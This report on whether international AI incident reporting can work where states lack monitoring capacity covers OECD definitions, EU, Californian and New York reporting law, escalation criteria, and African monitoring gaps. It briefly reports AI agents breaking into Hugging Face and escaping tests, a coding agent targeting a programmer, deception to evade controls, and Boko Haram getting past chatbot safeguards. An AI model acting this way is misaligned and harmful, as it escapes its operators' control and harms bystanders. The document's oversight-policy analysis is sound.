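# Can international AI incident reporting work where states lack monitoring capacity?

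## How an incident becomes a warning, and which steps need a capable state

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of harm from AI systems and passing them to people who can stop it from happening again. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run similar schemes for decades. AI incident reporting is newer, and it has been an international concern from the start because people in a hundred countries may use the same company's model on the same day. A fault that hurts somebody in one country probably exists in the others too, so governments, developers and researchers want reports to be shared across borders.

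Most states are badly placed to report AI incidents. To notice an AI failure, trace it to a system and investigate it, a state needs staff, access to data, legal powers and technical skill, which together make up its monitoring capacity. A low-capacity state lacks most of these, whatever its size or income, so a rich country where nobody monitors AI systems counts as one.

### The terms

Much of the official vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, to the running of critical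 infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. This definition can cover a car crash, a fraud that uses a faked video, and a biased hiring tool.

A serious incident is one that causes greater harm, such as a death, serious injury to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, and the laws that require companies to report set their own thresholds. Perset and Aranda also accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. This matters across borders because five mild poisonings in each of six countries may amount to a serious incident that none of the governments has seen.

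A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda place near misses among "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, along with events that did harm. A scheme that collects only incidents in the OECD's sense will therefore receive no reports of near misses. Below, "incident" means an event that caused harm.

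Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how an AI system behaves, and what it causes, after release. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says this monitoring is needed because checks before release are often insufficient: a dangerous model may pass them, and a safe one may become dangerous later. An early warning is one that reaches people who can act on it in time to prevent at least some of the harm.

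### One overdose, seven steps

Suppose a charity offers a free medical chatbot, built on a foreign company's general-purpose model, in a country with no AI regulator. A mother asks it how much fever syrup to give her two-year-old. She writes in a minority language with a few hundred thousand speakers. The chatbot confuses the word for a teaspoon with the word for a tablespoon and recommends three times the right dose. It answers correctly in English, so testing it in English would not reveal the fault.

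The kitchen case is imaginary, but an incident generally goes through the same steps to become a warning in another country. Someone notices the harm, links it to an AI system and reports it. A body receives the report and groups it with similar ones. Someone then investigates the cause, and others hear the warning and act.

Noticing the incident is the most local of these steps. The child has to reach a clinic, a nurse has to recognise an overdose rather than mistake it for a stomach bug, and somebody has to ask the mother, in her own language, how she arrived at the dose. This requires a working clinic but not an AI regulator. Families matter too. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which health workers' reports most often revealed new incidents, but reports from patients, relatives and hospital risk managers also helped. The developer could in principle spot the bad answer in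 its own records, if it has staff or software able to read the language well enough to see that the spoon is the wrong size. A foreign agency can do almost nothing at this step.

Somebody must then connect the overdose to the chatbot, which is easy here because the mother still has the conversation on her phone. Classifying the connection takes more thought. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers six categories. A wrong output that leads straight to harm is a direct cause. If a pharmacist had taken the dose from the chatbot and passed it on unchecked, the case would resemble the paper's example of over-reliance, in which a doctor accepts an AI tool's wrong treatment. If the mother had mistyped the child's weight, it would be a user error. A reporter may choose several categories, so the nurse need not decide on one. A journalist or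 lecturer who knows the language could do this step as well as an official.

Other harms leave no visible evidence, such as a screenshot, for the victim to report. A family that loses a welfare payment may never learn that software had a part in the decision. In July 2026 the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published an index of 135 countries. The announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, reports that 18% of them require disclosure of government AI systems. Where no such rule exists, even a victim who suspects that AI was involved may be unable to find out.

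Writing the report requires no state involvement. Perset and colleagues designed a common form with 29 fields that anyone who knows something about an incident can submit, including officials, campaign groups, developers' staff, users and victims. Only seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The nurse could fill these in during a quiet fifteen minutes if the form exists in a language they read and they trust that they won't lose their job for reporting.

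The report could go to a health ministry, a medicines regulator, the charity, the developer's support desk, a public incident database or an institute in another country, among others. Each would need a person or tool that can read it, and a reason to open it. Whether sending it counts as incident reporting depends on the definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defined the term narrowly at a 2026 workshop of NIST, the US standards institute. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body or authority, typically from industry and within a set period after the event. Under that definition, the nurse's message to a newspaper is not reporting, and a state with no designated authority cannot have any. The OECD form doesn't have this restriction,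 so people who have the Forum's kind of reporting in mind will be more pessimistic about low-capacity states than those thinking of the OECD's.

A fault in an AI system becomes visible when someone compares one overdose with a second from another district and a third from across the border, where people speak the same language. For that, the reports have to arrive in one place and contain details that match. On the OECD form, the AI system's name and version, its developer, the date and the country are all optional, and no field covers the language of the conversation. The fields are optional for a good reason, since a mother cannot know which version of a model she was talking to, but three valid reports could still describe the same fault without anyone noticing. Perset and colleagues leave operators of other reporting systems free to make more fields mandatory, and a health ministry would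 be wise to do so.

Overlapping reports also help with grouping. Wei and Heim cite the US register of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. A regional health body or the developer may be better placed to group reports than even a good national regulator. The regulator sees only one country, while the regional body sees several and the developer may hold conversations from all of them.

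Investigation is harder to delegate. The clinic can type the mother's question in again and get the same bad answer, which proves that the fault recurs but not how many other parents received that advice, since when, or why the model confuses two spoons. The charity may have records of the conversations, but the company has the model. A government can compel the company to help only if the company is subject to its law, and in practice that means the host state, where the developer is based. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who assessed 195 countries for the consultancy Oxford Insights, expect a clearer division between a handful of "model makers" and the "model takers" who manage AI's effects on their societies.

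Low-capacity states are worse off at this step, but the governments of the model makers do not fully control it either. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that the British institute gets access to models only when companies choose to cooperate, and that such institutes cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards. A UN scientific panel similarly found in 2026 that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, as the Kenyan outlet Citizen Digital reported in *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*.

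The last step is the warning, which somebody has to act on. The developer can correct the answer everywhere at once, or switch off dosing advice in that language until it has a correction. Regulators elsewhere can use the finding without repeating the investigation. But parents who have already written down the wrong dose need a notice in their own language, from a source they believe, on the radio or at the clinic. That work again falls to local institutions, which a reporting rule does not create. In its NIST slides, the Frontier Model Forum lists among common pitfalls the assumption that a duty to report can substitute for the capacity to respond.

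Few governments can require a repair either. The Global Center on AI Governance found that 47 of the 135 countries it covered have any framework on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, and that few require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local contexts. A company may leave this fault unfixed for months in a language with few paying customers, even if it would fix it quickly in Spanish.

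### Counting, learning and early warning

People want at least three things from incident reporting, and a state may be useless for one of them and perfectly adequate for another.

Some people want to use incident reports to count harms, sort them by type, and see whether the number is rising. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Such a rise could reflect more harm or more people looking for it. A country where nobody looks records zero incidents, just like a country where nothing went wrong, and skill elsewhere does not fill that gap. Weak monitoring in most of the world therefore makes it nearly impossible to compare countries or estimate a global rate.

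Learning from failures takes fewer cases but more detail about each. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post on the OECD's AI site, describes a healthcare system that gave White patients priority over Black patients because it used cost as a measure of medical need. Once developers and outside experts had understood the cause, they cut the bias by more than 80%. They did this from one well-understood case, without counting how many hospitals were affected. By the same reasoning, a single overdose with full records could be enough to fix the spoon, almost regardless of which country it came from. Wei and Heim observe that independent incident databases often lack the detail that learning requires. They also separate learning from accountability, meaning penalties and corrective orders for past harm. They argue that few systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine deters people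 from volunteering what they know.

Early warning of catastrophic risk is a different task. The risks include an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and nobody wants to wait for enough such events to show a trend. The useful signals are near misses and alarming test results. Many of them arise inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, before any outsider could observe them. Early warning therefore depends on speed, technical depth and access to a small number of companies, and so mostly on the capacity of the few states that host them. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum classifies much of this exchange as "information sharing", in which developers, researchers, governments and civil society continuously share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and separates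 it from reports that follow an incident.

Early warning may well not need low-capacity states for signals from inside a laboratory, but it can need them for misuse. Criminals who want to rehearse an AI-assisted attack on a power company have good reason to choose a country where no one will investigate closely. If they do, the state with the weakest monitoring will have the earliest evidence.

### How many states have an oversight body

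Few states have a public body that specialises in advanced AI. Wählisch lists AI safety institutes in ten countries: the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The European Union also has one. All of these except India's belong to the international network of such institutes, according to the membership that the British institute, AISI, gave in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany's government formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set one up, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

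Ten countries are about 5% of the 195 in the Oxford Insights index. A generous count that treats all 27 EU members as covered by the EU's own body reaches 36 countries, or 18%. China is on neither list, despite its technical skill. Institutes of this kind mainly test models, and the network's first joint guidance covers how to evaluate them, which is a very different task from answering a nurse's email about fever syrup.

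The evidence on regulation is more complete but less firm. The Global Center on AI Governance found a national AI policy or an equivalent in 73 of 135 countries, using data up to September 2025. Having a policy doesn't mean having a regulator, and where frameworks were active, the Center found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Rich states can also be slow. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the national authorities that would enforce the AI Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline, not all of them had formally done so.

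People disagree about which of the seven steps others can carry out in place of the state where the harm occurs. In the overdose case, a nurse, a charity, a journalist, the developer and a foreign agency could together carry out many of them. Noticing the sick child and reaching the other parents have to happen locally, but a clinic or a radio station may be able to do this where a ministry cannot. People also disagree about whether these substitutes would act soon enough, or at all, when the incident involves a small language and a country where they have little to gain.

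## What AI reporting rules exist and whom they bind

In the overdose case, the nurse may report what happened, but nobody has to. A law could require the charity or the developer to report. Low-capacity states would gain most from such a law, because a company can report an incident even if the local ministry has no staff. So it matters who has this duty today and whether it covers a child poisoned in another country.

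*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) breaks a reporting duty into four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The paper argues that if any element is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. Half of the schemes in the table below lack at least one.

### The European Union

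The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI products and for the large models underneath them. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and some medical devices. The provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) must report a serious incident to a national product regulator in the member state where it occurred. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers much the same harms as the OECD's, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the company must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within ten if somebody died, and within two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could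 obscure the cause.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may bind nobody yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now start in December 2027 for stand-alone uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A system already on sale by then stays outside the Act unless its maker later changes the design significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A system that hurts someone in 2026 therefore appears to trigger no duty under Article 73, even though Schwab and colleagues count the article as binding and in force.

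The Omnibus also changed who receives reports from some large companies. A company that builds both the model and the high-risk system on top of it generally reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on the same deadlines. So does the provider of high-risk AI built into a very large online platform. The AI Office must then inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the state where the harm happened. The AI Office can fine companies that break the rules, and can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it resists an inspection or ignores an order.

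Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" or face a fine. Schwab and colleagues class this duty as incomplete because it sets no fixed deadline. A Code of Practice sets staged deadlines, but only for companies that sign it. The Code also defines near misses, but it leaves developers to judge whether one has seriously undermined their own case that the model's risks are acceptable.

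The Act covers companies outside the EU more clearly than it covers harm outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, so a Korean company that sells there must report an injury in Spain. But Article 73 requires the report to go to the member state where the incident occurred, and Ghana is not a member state. For the companies it covers, the Omnibus replaced that clause with a duty to report "any serious incidents" to the AI Office. Neither that duty nor Article 55 specifies where the incident must occur. A lawyer could argue that both cover harm outside the EU, and the wording allows that reading but doesn't require it. If the fever-syrup chatbot ran on a systemic-risk model and the child suffered serious harm, its developer might have to report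 the incident to the AI Office, provided the developer learned of it.

### The United States

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test and attack someone else's systems, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The binding rules come from states. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

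The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. The risk must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI commits autonomously, or loss of control, so a wrong dose of fever syrup would not qualify however many children it harmed. Some incidents are reportable below these thresholds. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts once it has led to death, injury or property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count before any harm occurs.

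Members of the public may also report to California, so the nurse could in principle write to Sacramento. But the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, would require her to give reasons why the overdose qualifies, and there are none. The definition of a qualifying harm is based on numbers of people and dollar amounts and does not specify where they must be, so it seems to cover a disaster abroad. People abroad might not hear of the report, however, because the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The emergency office's first annual report to legislators is due on 1 January 2027.

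New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may accept federal rules in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators cut the fines by 90% before the law's start date, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California caps fines at $1 million per violation. A similar Illinois law, also with a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in early 2027.

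Both new laws use essentially California's definition, and Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, and the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta still doubt that the Act required a report, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

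In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force declared, without waiting for a statute, that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices. These define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses, which makes them broader than any of the binding laws.

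The American rules are also narrow because they concentrate on disasters and AI agents that escape human control. Most of the harm that a clinic would see involves neither. The fever-syrup chatbot, for example, answered the mother's question wrongly but never escaped anyone's control.

### The OECD's voluntary form

The OECD's common reporting framework accepts reports from anyone about harm anywhere. Perset and colleagues chose its 29 fields from 88 candidates in four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own portal of product recalls. They kept a field if it appeared in at least three of the four schemes or added an essential detail that the others lacked. They designed the framework to complement national rules and left each government to decide how to respond to a report.

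No one has to fill in the form or act on it. Perset and colleagues planned to build it into the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathered cases from news outlets, by opening the monitor to public submissions. The form may gain legal force indirectly if lawmakers copy it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align with the OECD monitor.

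| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the member state where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Fines | No addressee outside the EU |
| EU Article 75(1a), added by the Omnibus | Certain providers of high-risk systems, to the AI Office | Serious incident | As Article 73 | Fines | Unclear |
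| EU Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | Serious incident; near misses at the developer's judgement | Staged | None of its own | As Article 55 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Apparently covered |
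| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | Essentially as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently covered |
| US federal practices | Developers, to three federal agencies | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | None | Place is irrelevant |
| OECD framework | Anyone, to any body that adopts the form | AI incident or hazard | None | None | Covered |

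### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most states host no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, which they call AI middle powers: the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in the Asia-Pacific.

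Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms throughout. They accepted only primary texts, not news reports or summaries. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. They found 101 qualifying documents, including statutes, strategies and unpassed bills. They used the OECD's definition of a serious incident to decide what counted as a reporting duty. They recorded a confirmed absence when a completed search found nothing and an outside expert on that jurisdiction had nothing to add. This is the study's most useful feature, because readers of an ordinary inventory of laws can't tell a country with no rule from one that nobody examined.

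They recorded 27 operative provisions on incident reporting and 78 confirmed absences. They covered only twenty jurisdictions, so some must have several of the 78 absences, and the count by jurisdiction is easier to interpret. Ten of the twenty have no duty of their own to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Two of these, France and Germany, rely on EU law. The other eight have no such duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

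The existing provisions are mostly weak. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a definite deadline. Three have both a deadline and a consequence: the EU's Articles 73 and 75(1a), and a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Nine provisions address AI providers, but only three of these, all from the EU, are binding and in force.

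The study's sample of twenty leaves out the United States, and therefore SB 53, as well as China. It also leaves out the poorest states, such as Chad and Malawi. Kenya scores lowest in the sample on the study's index of economic and political weight. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty deliberately and warn against generalising from them. Still, states with fewer lawyers and regulators than Kenya are unlikely to have stronger duties.

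The study may also understate how much reporting countries require or receive. It would omit a hospital's ordinary duty to report injuries from medical devices unless the text addressed general-purpose AI. It would also omit a duty to report near misses, because it counted only duties to report actual harm. The study coded what documents require rather than what people do. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a country without binding rules might still receive reports.

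The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mainly Chinese group with international contributors, reports a similar result for a different set of 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Schwab and colleagues also noticed that every duty they found requires one company or public body to report on its own affairs. None requires anyone to combine reports across companies, and no document creates a body to do so. This gap matters more for early warning than any missing fine. If the same spoon error appeared in three companies' models, each company could report it perfectly, and no official would have to notice that the reports match.

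### Channels borrowed from other fields

A country without an AI reporting law can use its existing reporting laws for other kinds of incidents. Schwab and colleagues found eight provisions that send AI incidents through existing channels for cyberattacks, financial crime, personal data or online safety.

India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, already requires cyber incidents to be reported within six hours, and its guidelines now list AI-assisted exploitation among these incidents. Online intermediaries must also report certain illegal material to the authorities or risk losing their legal protection for what users post. In the sample, this is the only binding duty in force outside the EU that applies to a private actor, and it covers platforms, not model developers. India's planned national AI incident database, by contrast, deliberately carries no penalties.

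South Korea has a binding AI statute with duties for the builders of large models, but neither the statute nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Incident reporting appears instead in voluntary guidelines that cover only the financial sector. Under these guidelines, banks and other financial companies should report immediately to their supervisor when an AI incident that could become systemic has occurred or may occur. Including incidents that "may occur" extends the guidelines to near misses, which no binding law in the sample covers. A draft notice for operators of the largest models was out for consultation in mid-2026 and may close part of the gap.

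Borrowing an existing regulator has advantages for a low-capacity state. Companies already know how to contact the regulator, and the state doesn't have to wait for parliament to act. Financial supervisors also have leverage over banks that an AI ministry lacks, because they are likely to raise ignored guidance at a bank's next inspection. In some places, financial rules also require firms to group failures that share a cause, which none of the AI rules in the sample do.

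The weakness of borrowed reporting channels is that they keep their original triggers. The fever-syrup chatbot leaked no data, suffered no outage and moved no money, so the overdose would not trigger a report even in a country with first-rate cyber, privacy and banking regulators. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, seven of the eight borrowed routes also rest on guidance, not law.

### Whether the triggers catch real incidents

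A duty can have all four elements and still miss the incidents it exists for. Gomez and colleagues built a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on rules from health, finance and nuclear safety, and then ran ten cases through it. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause, and how sure can anyone be?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for instance for military systems?
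3. Did the AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates at once, with or without harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
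7. Would permanent damage in one country spread to others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that exists elsewhere?

The case then ends in escalation, in an alert, which means sharing information or supporting a country that lacks capacity, or in a discard.

The procedure escalated five of the ten cases: a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, a flood of sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and propaganda planted in AI training data. It issued alerts for an exposed database at a platform for AI agents and for a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work. It discarded a military case, a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a violent user, and, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, an alleged plot in India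 to use the poison ricin.

The paper gives the ricin case too little attention. An incident is excluded at the first question if nobody can show that AI played a part, and showing that may require seized devices, company records and people who can interpret both. Incidents in the states least able to show this would be excluded before anyone had considered how serious they were.

The exercise tests existing law only indirectly. Gomez and colleagues applied their own procedure to the cases, not the AI Act or SB 53, and based their criticisms of those laws on a comparison of the legal texts with what the cases had exposed. They chose the ten cases themselves and accept that other assessors might decide some of them differently. The scoring also left room for judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category of the numerical scale,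 but both met the severity criterion once the assessors treated many small harms as one.

Their explanation of the failures is more persuasive than the scores. Triggers depend on definitions, because nobody can apply a threshold to a harm that has no agreed category. Definitions depend on data, because a category is useless if no one can observe what belongs in it. Missing data therefore weakens both, so a low-capacity state could copy the best reporting law in the world and still receive almost no reports.

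Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that lead to missed incidents. One is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. Under such a rule, the developer would not have to report what it saw, even if it was the only witness. Of the triggers in the EU Act and California's SB 53, they find that only SB 53's clause on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm, though the EU Act has a partial exception for fundamental rights.

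Reporting rules can miss severe harm when they judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each might count as minor or moderate, but the total was plainly severe. DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, already requires firms to add up related failures with a common cause. SB 53 refers to a "single incident" and has no such provision.

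Some thresholds are also impossible to test. Before a company can report a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, somebody has to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches it, and find signs of a breach in the company's data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude all incidents of moderate severity. DORA falls between the two, with measures such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states.

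The last pattern, and the hardest to fix, is that reporting laws assume an event with a beginning and an end, and some harms have neither. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating this as an incident would trigger constant reports that are no use to anyone, while excluding it would leave it outside the reporting laws.

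Gomez and colleagues propose adapting the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the reportable event would be an abnormal rise in a known harm. That requires a baseline, but a few private developers hold most of the data for one, and until they count the same things, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

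## Two views of why states do not report: they cannot see, or they will not tell

Reporting laws depend on data about AI harms, which may be missing either because nobody collected it or because someone who has it wants to keep it quiet. People who stress the lack of collection want to fund monitoring in the countries that have the least of it, and they expect reports to follow. Those who stress secrecy expect new monitors to learn a lot but report very little of it.

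### Capacity first

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) makes the most direct case for building capacity. African countries supply only a few per cent of the incidents in public databases. Iradukunda, who studies frontier AI governance in the Global South at the ILINA Program, attributes this to how little African countries monitor AI harms. She does not blame the databases, since they can only collect what is already public. The African incidents that do surface are mostly deepfakes, scams and fraud, plausibly because such harms are easy to discover. A harm spread thinly over many people, or one inside a government office, stays hidden. If she is right, the records are misleading about the kind of harm as well as the amount.

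The conclusion that capacity should come first depends on three premises: AI does much of its harm where few people watch it, nobody learns from unreported harm, and a global system has every gap that its members have.

African governments talk more about adopting AI than about monitoring it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries. All thirteen strategies heavily emphasise development, while six give safety little prominence. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the same priority when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states it measured. According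 to the Human Rights Research Center, the countries of East Africa and the Horn have no mechanism for reporting AI incidents.

Speeches and strategies show what governments pay attention to, not necessarily what goes wrong. There is some evidence of harm itself. JURIST's *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026) describes a police assessment that documented more than 600,000 cases of sextortion, in which criminals frequently used AI-generated media. But cybercrime is among the easier harms to see, so we can learn little from the figure about the hidden harms that worry Iradukunda most.

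In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), of the think tank Research ICT Africa, explains why less visible harms might be worse where institutions are weak. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and on whom. Her examples include a credit score that shuts out informal workers, a welfare system that allows no appeal, and a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had rendered antibiotics as insecticides. A model can pass every laboratory test and still cause such harms, because the tests did not cover the language or ministry in which it is used. Orembo adds that safety tools designed in rich countries rely on courts, regulators and newspapers to "convert disclosure into consequences". Without these institutions, a company could publish an excellent transparency report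 and no action would follow.

The premise that nobody learns from unreported harm matters because the same models are sold nearly everywhere. Iradukunda's strongest example is Boko Haram, the armed group based around Lake Chad. Investigators found in July 2026 that it had got round the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek and used them to plan attacks and to design and troubleshoot weapons. The group has ties to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose branches share techniques. Islamic State's Somali branch had already tested commercial drones in Somalia and told other branches what it learned, and a way around a chatbot's safeguards is much easier to share than a drone.

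*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. Most safety tests are designed and validated in Western settings, and a system that meets unfamiliar conditions may behave in ways the tests did not predict, a problem called distributional shift. Ireri and colleagues considered whether African conditions would create their own forms of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. They concluded that Africa is more likely to expose failures common to all deployments. On that view, the fever-syrup error matters to a parent in Norway, because whatever makes a model confuse two spoons in one language may make it confuse something else in another. Ireri and colleagues reach this conclusion by reasoning about how models fail. A list of faults that appeared first in Africa and later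 elsewhere would be better evidence, but poor monitoring prevents anyone from compiling one.

A developer may spot a fault in its own records, so "teaches nobody" is a little too strong. But other developers and other governments would learn of the fault only if the company told them.

The last premise, that a global system inherits every gap, is weakest-link reasoning. A dyke protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. Orembo makes the related point that international coordination could scale up the world's blind spots if countries agree on an incomplete definition of safety. If every safety institute runs the same tests, they will all miss the same things.

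People who want capacity first can also argue that building it works. According to the World Bank, Mozambique's score on the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index rose from 24.18 in 2020 to 66.1 in 2024, above the African average of 57, though a higher score does not necessarily mean that the country detects more incidents. States also share bad news when they have somewhere to send it. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* draws on information from law enforcement in 36 countries. Police may find this easier than other officials do, since criminals are to blame for cybercrime, while the blame for faulty welfare software falls on the minister who bought it.

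### Willingness first

The rival view is that those who already know about incidents will not tell. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Those companies have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about capabilities and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. The security motive is reasonable, because publishing a way around a safeguard also tells criminals about it, but secrecy still leaves a foreign health ministry unaware of the weakness.

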